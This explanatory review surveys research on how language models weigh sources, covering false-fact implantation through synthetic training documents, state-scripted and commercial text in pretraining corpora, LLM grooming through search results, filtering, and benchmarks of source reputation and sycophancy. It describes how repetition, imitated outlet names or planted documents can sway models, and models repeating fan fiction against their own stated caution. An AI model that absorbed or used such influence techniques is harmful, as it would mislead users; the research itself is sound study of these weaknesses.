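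These experiments concern behaviour, and facts may stay tied to their context less reliably. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a system prompt stating the document's false claim. At their lowest learning rate (the size of each update), the model believed a claim only when the prompt contained it. At two and four times that rate, belief with the prompt was no stronger, but the model also began to believe the claim without it. Whether a claim stays tied to its context can therefore depend on the learning rate, which has nothing to do with the source. They trained only a small set of added weights, so their learning rates don't indicate what would happen in full pretraining.

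### Why source tags mattered and institutions did not

In the experiments on implicit meta-learning, a random tag changed how much a model learned, but here the name of a respected institution made no such difference. One difference between the experiments is that the tags had a record the model could check against other text. The fictional institutions that Slocum and colleagues used had no such record. The famous ones have a reputation, but a model may never have needed it to predict which claims other documents would support.

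Their main method included a tag that appeared only on false documents. But the ordinary web pages in the mix rarely covered the subject of the implanted claims, so little in the data showed that tagged documents were unreliable. The models believed the claims in conversations without the tag.

The amount of evidence also differs. The effect of the tags was small, and thousands of documents pushing one claim could outweigh it. In the earlier share example, five independent recommendations from analysts would raise a reader's belief from 0.3 to above 0.99. A hundred independent ones from touts would also raise it to about 0.99, even though the reader gives each one almost no weight. A model need not follow this arithmetic, but a test with 40,000 documents could similarly miss a real discount. The training mix also contained no competing documents, whereas Li and colleagues measured preferences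 between conflicting accounts.

The surprise account of inoculation does not explain the tag results, because the model predicted definitions with the two tags about equally well.

Lay language lowered belief on some tests, and warnings lowered it for egregious claims, which rules out the explanation that belief was too strong for any change to the documents to weaken. The data don't show whether the institutions made no measurable difference because they had no track record, because the effect was too small to detect among so many documents, or because the model recognised the text as synthetic whatever names it contained.

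Training on fewer documents would help answer the question. Belief in the implanted claims usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a difference between sources should be easiest to see in that range. It would also help to train the same model on documents from both kinds of institution, each making different claims, as was done with the two tags. In the experiment on credibility, each model was trained on only one version of the documents, so it had no contrast to learn from.

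## Coordinated and commercial text in real training data

Suppose a reader gives a cordless drill a 0.3 chance of being good, then finds ten favourable reviews of it. Customers are twice as likely to praise a good drill as a bad one, so each independent review doubles the odds. If ten customers wrote the reviews separately, the reader's belief should rise above 0.99. If one disinterested customer wrote all ten, the last nine add nothing and belief reaches only about 0.46. If a seller who praises nearly everything wrote them, it stays near 0.31. In general,

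odds after reading = (0.3 / 0.7) × rᵏ,

where k is the number of independent sources and r is how much likelier each one is to praise a good drill than a bad one. Astroturfing makes k look like ten when it is one, and hides the fact that r is close to 1.

A reader usually has to guess which case applies. Suppose customers praise 80% of good drills and 40% of bad ones, while sellers run campaigns for 95% of good drills and 90% of bad ones, the same rates as the stock tout. The reader initially allows a 10% chance that a seller writes all the reviews. Ten customers would rarely all praise a drill, so ten positive reviews raise the probability of a campaign to about 0.76, and the probability that the drill is good reaches only 0.48. Even if the reader had initially allowed only a 1% chance of a campaign, that probability would reach only 0.84.

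During pretraining, every copy of a claim adjusts the model's weights, with no built-in correction for copies that come from the same source. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which partly corrects for this. But deduplication compares wording, so it can't detect that one seller wrote ten differently worded reviews.

### State text on other people's websites

Coordinated text is hard to study because its authors hide that they are coordinating. Chinese state media are an exception, since the government issues scripts for newspapers to print and researchers can trace the wording. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies that start from this material in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches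 Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they searched for wording from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus that its developers had already cleaned and deduplicated.

The search compared sequences of five words. If a and b record how often each sequence appears in two documents, the documents' cosine similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical proportions. Waight and colleagues counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

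About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was between 3% and 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, and close to the average for pages about football or the weather. The same method matched only 0.13% of pages to Chinese Wikipedia.

Only 12.2% of the matched pages came from a known government or news domain. The true share is probably higher, because the list of domains was incomplete. Still, the ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matched pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. Waight and colleagues think that more of the matches come from official phrasing spreading across the Chinese internet than from newspapers carrying scripts. A match therefore doesn't prove that the page's author works for the state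 or agrees with it. Even a critical article could match if it quoted a script at length.

For a model, the result resembles astroturfing whether or not anyone intended it. Metadata conditioning, which puts a web address above each page, would label most of these passages with the names of unrelated sites.

### Counting state media by website

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media by website instead. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two other public corpora built from Common Crawl, for 1,183 web addresses of state outlets. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. The corpora's developers removed duplicates only within each crawl, and removing them across the whole collection would leave only 58 million articles. A model trained on everything would therefore see the average distinct article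 about twice.

"State media" here includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the table separates out the outlets that governments control.

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
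| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share is 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the teams used different corpora and definitions, but counting by website always misses state wording that appears on other sites.

In English, state media make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of each crawl. Controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The latest jump happened mainly because independent outlets' pages fell several-fold as publishers opted out of web crawlers. A corpus can thus shift towards self-interested authors even if they write no more than before.

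These proportions affect whether a model could learn to discount state media. In the source-tag experiments, a model learned to discount a source only because other documents contradicted it. There is plenty of English text that could contradict a state outlet, but much less in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues also point out that governments with strong media control censor as well as publish. If a government removes the text that would contradict its claims, its outlets will agree with most of what remains, and a model trained on that text could learn to treat them as reliable.

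Even in English, one government can supply far more text than its opponent. WorldStateMedia's case study covers 215,984 English articles from outlets that Russia controls and 4,066 from outlets that Ukraine controls. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. A model that weighted state media by number of articles would give the Russian outlets about fifty times as much weight as the Ukrainian ones, although the independent press also covers the subject.

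### What training on scripted news did

Text can be in a corpus without influencing a model, so Waight and colleagues next tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media. Models from the GPT and Claude families, all released by 2024, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. The models did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

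Official language might simply be easier to guess. To check this, the researchers measured how varied the endings of each phrase were in a sample of CulturaX, using its entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with ending x. The state phrases had more varied endings than the comparison phrases, so predictable language doesn't explain the result. The models had probably trained on this material. But a model that completes a slogan has shown only that it can imitate the source, which is compatible with giving the slogan no weight.

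The third study tested what such text does to a model's answers. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese text and probably almost no state-coordinated media. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled media, which they matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
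- random CulturaX pages of similar length, without the state-coordinated text.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and then trained each copy to answer questions, using a set of mostly English instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a Llama 2 model given only the instruction training.

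All three sets made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After just 6,400 examples of it, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. General state media had the second-largest effect and ordinary Chinese text the smallest, according to a summary by the researchers' centre at New York University. The difference is visible in answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples.

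| Additional training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| Random web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |

The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was smaller when they used Chinese instructions in the last step, so its size depends partly on how a developer turns the base model into an assistant.

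### Whether this rules out discounting

The experiment rules out a complete discount. A model that gave scripted news no weight would not have moved further towards the government's position after training on it than after training on random web pages.

The model could still be partly discounting scripted articles. Suppose a scripted article contains three times as many favourable claims as an article from other state media, and the model gives each scripted claim half as much weight. The scripted article would still shift the model 1.5 times as much. Matching the articles by topic, year and length does not solve this, because the topics were as broad as "business and finance". Scripted articles also repeat key phrases more consistently, and consistency made implanted documents much more effective.

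To measure the discount, the researchers would have needed a fourth set of documents in which disinterested authors made the same claims. In the mining-licence test's terms, the experiment gives a rough value for I(tout) but none for I(analyst), so D remains unknown. A follow-up could take specific claims from the scripts, such as a fall in poverty in one province, and attribute them to a party newspaper in one run and to independent foreign economists in another. Both runs would need the same wording, with no source named in the test questions.

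This model also probably had little chance to learn to discount state media. Llama 2 had trained on very little text from Chinese newspapers, so it couldn't have learned their record from their own articles, though it may have seen English text about Chinese state media. Each copy was then trained on only one set of documents, with no rival reports to contradict them. The state text came last, when training tends to have more influence on a model's answers. Waight and colleagues accept that this order exaggerates the effect compared with real pretraining, where such text is mixed in with everything else.

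The outcome measure is also limited. The 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so each answer might have changed only slightly. A separate test that rated each answer on its own also found the largest increase after scripted news. Favourability covers tone as well as belief. A model just trained on thousands of official articles may sound like them when a question in Chinese mentions a Chinese leader, regardless of what it would predict about an election or a poverty figure.

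The results in other languages suggest that what the model learned was partly tied to context. After training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, its answers about China's political system also became more favourable in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. All three share tokens with simplified Chinese. The effect on English answers was smaller. If the model had applied one belief about China's political system to every question, the language should have made less difference.

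### Asking in the state's own language

Waight and colleagues used this dependence on language to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training data they could not inspect. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each prompt had been in. For questions about China, the research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from chance.

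With a language model as the judge, the gap also appeared in newer models and was larger in the more capable ones:

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer about China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier. The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

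The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free. In countries with the freest press, the two languages differed little, and some models were slightly less favourable in the local language. The pattern generally held when the researchers compared the local language with Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

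Taken alone, the comparison of languages could be explained without state direction, because people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. The study of 37 countries makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since national pride would have to vary with press freedom to account for the results. Waight and colleagues argue that state media control best explains all six studies together.

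It is harder to tell whether the models treat the state text as true or only imitate it. In the mixture formula, a question in Chinese makes Chinese sources more probable, so a model could give the Chinese government's answer in Chinese and a foreign newspaper's in English without treating either as true. The gap is larger in more capable models, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone teaches a model to discount state media. But more capable models may be better at matching an answer to its context, and all of these models had been through post-training, which could also have affected the gap.

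Coordination may have this effect whatever its purpose. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models in a similar way. They expect any institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few outsiders use.

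Evidence from base models is available for political text more generally. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and found that about 5.4% of pretraining documents leaned left or right. For each of eight policy issues, they calculated

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against. They then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The balance in the data correlated strongly with the models' own positions (r = 0.88), and the relationship was already present in most of the base models.

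This looks like counting, but a uniform discount would produce the same correlation. If the data scored 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 on three issues and a model scored 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, the model would have halved the weight of every political author, and the correlation would be perfect. Many political authors are also sincere, so the result provides little evidence about whether models take motive into account.

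### Sellers' pages

Commercial text is common enough on the web that Wettig and colleagues gave product pages their own category when they sorted a corpus by format. How much of it reaches a corpus depends on how developers collect the pages. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) reports considerably more advertising and shopping pages in a crawl of British sites than in a corpus of pages that had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. Requiring upvotes let readers filter the pages, but a promoter with several accounts could supply the votes.

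The Chinese part of CulturaX also contains a lot of commercial text. Waight and colleagues classed five of its ten most frequent domains as commercial, including a travel agency and a cloud-computing company. A single hairdressing site supplied 110,622 pages, while Chinese Wikipedia supplied roughly 76,000, or about 0.04% of the corpus. Wikipedia's share may be this low because deduplication removed articles that other sites had copied.

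A model would need enough text from each seller to learn that seller's record before it could discount sellers individually. In the main source-tag experiment, each tag appeared on 1,000 definitions, and the effect was still small. In the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied, only about one domain in 800 had more than 1,000 documents (about 18,500 domains, compared with 14.7 million that had fewer). Larger corpora would include more such domains, but for most sellers a model would have to rely on features that sellers share.

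*Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) examines advertorials, which are paid pages written to resemble journalism, and finds that 44.5% of them promote health products or services. The pages are mostly text meant for the reader and largely avoid the complex structure and search-engine markup of other sites. A crawler can easily store such a page as clean prose, and a classifier that sorts pages by format might well label it a news article. The study covers the live web, so it doesn't show how many advertorials end up in training data.

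None of these figures shows what a base model learns from sellers. If it recommends a heavily advertised brand, it may have absorbed the advertising, or it may have learned from customers who like the product. One way to separate these would be to train on invented brands and vary two quantities independently: n, the number of pages by independent reviewers who praise the brand, and m, the number by its seller. If the model's preference for a brand in neutral questions is roughly

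αn + βm,

then β equal to α means that it counts pages regardless of author, and β below α means that it discounts the seller. The experimenter should also vary how many sellers wrote the m pages. A model that corrects for astroturfing would respond less to a hundred pages from one seller than to a hundred from different sellers, even if the wording varied equally in both cases.

### Training or live search

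Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so self-interested authors can influence answers through search results as well as training data. People easily confuse the two, as in a 2025 dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. Commentators took this as evidence of "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with text so that models will train on it.

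Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in an article for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. These references appeared mostly when a question concerned a narrow claim that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed the references to these gaps in coverage, where a search engine returns whatever is available.

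The two tests used different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Neither rate measures what the models had learned in training. A link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot retrieved it, but a false answer without a link could come from either training or search. If the chatbot still gives the false answer when the question is repeated with search off, the answer comes from the weights. If a claim first appeared after the model's training data ended, the model can only have found it through search.

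Li, Haider and colleagues tested the search route alone, without changing the models' weights. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, sometimes after supplying relevant articles from Wikipedia or state media. Supplying Wikipedia articles made the models' English answers agree more with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight settings. Supplying state media articles reduced agreement with Wikipedia's account in eight of sixteen settings and increased it in two.

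The models' answers were most inconsistent across languages when the question in each language came with English articles from the state media of the country that speaks it. For Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the measure of bias between languages then exceeded 100%. Mixing articles from all the countries involved made answers more consistent but brought agreement with Wikipedia to its lowest level. So these models failed to discount self-interested sources in context, but we can't tell from this how much they would have absorbed from the same articles during training.

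The Llama 2 experiment isolates the other route, since that model couldn't search and could draw only on its weights. The distinction also matters to developers, because removing a site from the training data doesn't stop an assistant from finding it through search.

### Filtering

Developers can discount manipulative authors themselves by leaving their text out of the training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how the Latvian company Tilde did this for Russian propaganda when it trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. It first blocked websites on public lists, such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained hostile material about Ukraine and the West.

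Tilde therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. It removed every cluster whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which cut about 5% of the documents.

The filter selects text by subject, regardless of who wrote it. It removes an independent Russian reporter's account of the war along with the state's version, but keeps state praise for a new hospital. Bergmanis and colleagues compare their base model with others on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, which would not show whether the filter changed the model's answers about the war.

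Blocking websites targets authors more precisely but catches little of the copied text. In CulturaX, blocking every known Chinese government and news domain would remove 7.64% of the Chinese pages but only 12.2% of those that match state-coordinated media. About 97% of the removed pages would not be matches. Searching for the copied wording would work better, but only if the developer has the original scripts.

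General quality filters aren't designed to detect motive either. Wettig and colleagues studied two such filters. One scores educational value, and the other selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Much of the first filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. When the researchers matched that mix but chose pages at random within each topic and format, they kept 84% of the filter's average gain on standard tests. The same method kept only 35% of the second filter's gain. A well-written press release on an educational subject could pass either filter.

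Filtering may also make it harder for a model to learn to discount self-interested or manipulative authors. If a developer removes most of the state's articles about a war, along with the independent reports that contradict them, the model loses examples that could teach it to distrust the state's outlets. It would be less prepared for propaganda that gets through the filter or that an assistant later finds through search.

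## Which sources finished models favour

When an assistant searches the web, a site's name is often the clearest clue to how far to trust a page. Training may have given the model a view of the site's reputation, which here means the standing the model gives a named outlet, journal or shop. Finished models do have such views, some of them strong, but reputation affects their choice between two sources far more than how much they believe a single one.

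### Identical text under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but attributed to different outlets. The models had to pick the story with the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would pick each outlet about half the time. Small Llama and Qwen models came fairly close, while larger models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 had much stronger preferences. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets in a similar order.

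The preferences varied sensibly with the subject. In a version with research papers, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The preferences also varied with the form of the source's name, which is harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the prompt gave its name, but only 53% of the time when the prompt gave its handle on X, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it gave the address of its X page. The model's preference for the organisation did not reliably extend to its handle. Khan and colleagues also warn that a promoter might gain an outlet's reputation by imitating its name, because models favoured similar-looking names to a similar degree.

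Khan and colleagues also gave models real articles to judge, rather than outlet names alone. The articles covered 3,855 events and came from AllSides, a site that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports side by side. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlet labels, the models' choices shifted with the labels. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions worked better when they named something to look for. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

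The percentages from the matched stories measure how consistently a model picks one source over another, not how much more weight it gives that source. Because the two stories differ only in the source's name, even a very slight preference could determine every comparison.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the size of the preference. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or product. If P₀ is the probability of the first table's answer when neither table has a source, and P₁ is its probability when both do, the preference for the first source is

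P₁ − P₀.

The sources were invented too, so no model could have learned their track records. But 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. Models therefore apply reputation to types of source as well as to familiar names. Discounting a stock tout with an unfamiliar username would require the same ability.

Repeating a source was enough to overturn these preferences. When one social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured its answer over the government's. The repeat shifted the preference by 30 percentage points on average, almost as much as a separate table from a second user who agreed (34 points). When the researchers listed both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points. The preference therefore depended mostly on the number of copies and little on the number of people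 behind them, a weakness that astroturfing exploits. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped only partly. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed nearly four-fifths of the effect in Gemma 3 4B.

### When a source has no rival

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested sources one at a time with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. A model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then tell it that a named news site gives a particular figure and ask again. That figure is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and the site is one of 132 real ones with known reliability ratings.

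Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in a model's answer had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers also compared trials with the same question and the same distortion, which removes differences in scale between questions that could hide a stronger relationship. In these comparisons, the more reliable site produced the larger change just 51 to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

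Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but not at using the reliability of its source. GPT-5, the newest model tested but since superseded, had a correlation of 0.03 with reliability, compared with 0.06 for the older GPT-4o.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before answering again, to separate misjudging a site from failing to use a correct judgement. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual reliability, and the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their ratings, so both failures contribute. The 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings, because they rated each site after seeing the claim, and an absurd claim could lower both the rating and the change. Asking for a rating helped a little, raising the correlation between the changes and actual reliability to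 0.09.

*The SMeL Test* shows how much difference a rival source makes. In one task, the only page with an answer was a piece of fan fiction, a post from 4chan or an unattributed, conspiratorial document. The model had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had no better source. In another task, a reliable source such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave a different answer from the poor source. The ranges below cover these three kinds of poor source.

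| Model | Answered from a poor source with no rival | Failed to give the reliable source's answer when the two conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91–96% | 18–43% |
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–16% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% |

(For o3, the 28% comes from a single pairing, and its other rates were 8% or lower.)

OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated fan fiction when nothing contradicted it, and almost always rejected it when *Britannica* did. The repetition may partly reflect a tendency to answer rather than leave a question blank, since a model can repeat a figure without giving it much credence. But models also failed to follow their own warnings. In a summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story only if something else supported it. Nothing else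 supported it, but the summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the story.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar lapse with statistics. Six models could usually identify the flaw in an impossible statistic when they saw the claim alone. But when one of four sources made the same claim, they chose that source as the most credible 76 to 100% of the time. A promoter could apparently gain credibility by adding precise but impossible numbers.

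The case with no competing source is closer to pretraining, where a tout's post usually appears without an analyst's report beside it. *The SMeL Test* suggests that the models fail partly because they rarely see two documents on the same subject together, and so get little practice at comparing sources.

### Trust that depends on the subject

Models can use a source's track record when the prompt includes one. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes an invented village where two people forecast the river level for 20 weeks. One is right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave new forecasts from the better forecaster 16 to 41 points more credence on a 100-point scale.

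The researcher then had one of the two forecasters endorse a natural or spiritual explanation of a local event, such as a summer fever caused by nearby goat pens or by the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models believed a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points. This gap between natural and spiritual explanations persisted in four of those five models when the prompt described a village where spirits exist, so low starting belief in spirits may not explain it.

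These models evidently don't apply one trust score to everything a source says. When the better forecaster said that a river spirit advised him, the effect of his record on natural explanations fell by 5 to 18 points, although the record was the same. That is encouraging, since the right discount for a seller also depends on the claim. However, the models were adjusting for competence, in this case how he claimed to know things, rather than for self-interest, since nobody in the village gains from being believed.

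Another experiment in the study suggests that models also find speakers more credible when their language fits their role. The researcher attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the physicist more credible, but most of the models favoured the spiritual leader. When the researcher rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most favoured the physicist. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it illustrates the tendency but doesn't measure it. A promoter who poses as an analyst and writes fluent financial prose might benefit from the same tendency.

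### Pretraining or later training

The similar rankings that Khan and colleagues found could come from pretraining, since developers use much of the same web text. But developers also use similar post-training methods, and some train on text that other companies' models wrote, so we can't determine the cause from the similarity alone.

Khan and colleagues looked for a direct link between pretraining data and the rankings by counting how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Pretraining could still have shaped the rankings, because the counts didn't distinguish praise from criticism.

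If models do learn outlets' reputations during pretraining, they could learn them from other documents that support an outlet's claims, as in the source-tag experiments, or from what people write about the outlet. A thousand pages that call a newspaper reliable could lead a model to rank it highly without changing how much the model learns from the newspaper's own articles. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports locating such reputations inside models that process images and text, but their location doesn't show which way the models learned them.

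Post-training can also change which sources a model favours. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning written by its R1 model. Their source preferences differed markedly, though the DeepSeek model may have picked up preferences from R1 that came from R1's own pretraining.

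The most direct evidence comes from Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Before a multiple-choice question, they inserted a sentence such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B", where B was wrong. They then measured how far the sentence moved the model from its own answer towards B:

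push = log(p_own / p_B) without the sentence − log(p_own / p_B) with it.

Mentioning the letter B makes a model more likely to choose it, so the researchers compared endorsements of B with a sentence that mentioned B without endorsing it. In base models, a professor's endorsement multiplied the odds of B by about 2.7 relative to the mention. An endorsement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had almost no effect beyond the mention. Pretraining alone had therefore taught these models to discount, to some extent, a source that the context describes as unreliable.

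Post-training enlarged the differences in some families. In the finished OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, the professor's endorsement added two to four units, which multiplied the odds by 7 to 55. In the Llama 3.1 family, its effect was about the same as in the base model. After post-training, models in every family applied a small extra discount to the unreliable stranger. His endorsement still made B more likely than no sentence at all, even though an endorsement from someone who is nearly always wrong is a reason to avoid B.

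Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between sentences and found that base models and the finished models trained from them agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Several of the comparisons concern wording, such as "said" against "insisted", and only one compares a credible third party with an unreliable one, so the result is limited evidence that the models rank sources the same way.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Four of their five base models abandoned correct answers in response to misleading cues less than 5% as often as the corresponding assistants did. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only when a cue's influence exceeds the model's initial preference for that answer, so counting changed answers can miss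 real influence. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the base models in Yao's single-question tests changed their answers more often than the assistants did. Differences between the studies' prompts may explain the remainder. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare sources, and most of their cues, such as incorrect worked examples, had no source to judge. The cue closest to having one was an answer suggested by the user, which left a clear trace in the base models' activations.

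None of this shows when in pretraining a preference between sources appears. Yao and colleagues cite work on OLMo 3 that found an internal direction linked to sycophancy very early in pretraining, but agreeing with a user differs from ranking outlets. The test with invented newspapers and social media users would suit closely spaced checkpoints from a base model's pretraining, since the model doesn't have to know particular outlets.

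*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of pretraining and finetuning by training each of two base models on each of two sets of instruction data. The study concerns cognitive biases, which it traces mainly to pretraining. The same design would show whether a model's ranking of outlets follows its base model or its instruction data.

### What an outlet's name leaves out

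A reputation is an average over everything a source publishes, so it can be accurate overall and badly wrong about one article. Suppose a respected newspaper normally recommends shares as reliably as the disinterested analyst in the earlier example, but one in twenty of its articles about shares is paid for and recommends them as freely as the tout. A reader who knows only the newspaper's name should raise the probability that a recommended share is good from 0.30 to

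(0.3 × 0.8075) / (0.3 × 0.8075 + 0.7 × 0.235) ≈ 0.60.

Here 0.8075 and 0.235 are the newspaper's overall rates of recommending good and bad shares. If the article was paid for, the right figure is 0.31. Knowing the newspaper's record better would not lead the reader to that figure, because the reader needs to know who paid for this article.

Well-known outlets have published sponsored articles that look like ordinary news. *Paid to Look Like Truth* describes a 2013 story in *The Atlantic* that praised the leader of the Church of Scientology, looked like the magazine's other articles, and turned out to be sponsored. More recently, Australian outlets ran articles promoting gas without disclosing that the fossil fuel industry had paid for them. The study's own data concern a different practice, in which about a third of news sites, including *The Guardian* and CNN, carry adverts that lead to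 promotional pages hosted elsewhere. Those pages would enter a training corpus under their own web addresses, whereas a sponsored article on a newspaper's site would enter under the newspaper's address.

If a finished model's choices follow the outlet's name even when the story comes from a rival with different politics, as the label swaps on AllSides suggest, they would probably also follow the name when the story comes from an advertiser.

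Preferences between kinds of source have the same limitation. The government agencies that models ranked highest in the test with invented sources included civil registries, which are sensible authorities on dates of birth. A ministry describing its own war is also a government source, but it has a strong reason to mislead. Private individuals ranked near the bottom. A model that judged by kind of source alone would give a newspaper's sponsored review of a drill more weight than the opinion of a customer who has used the drill for three years and has nothing to sell.

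## Whether finished models allow for a speaker's motives

A sponsored review and a customer's opinion differ in who gains if the reader believes them. When a prompt reveals that difference, a model can allow for it without knowing anything about the outlet. Wu and colleagues tested finished models using psychologists' findings on how much a listener should allow for a speaker's motives. The models did well on short, explicit cases and poorly on real adverts.

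### A rational model of interested advice

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, treat advice as something a speaker chooses in order to get a result. Suppose the listener may take some action a, such as buying a fund. The action is worth R_L(a) to the listener and R_S(a) to the speaker. The speaker weighs the two by a benevolence λ, which runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic):

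R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a).

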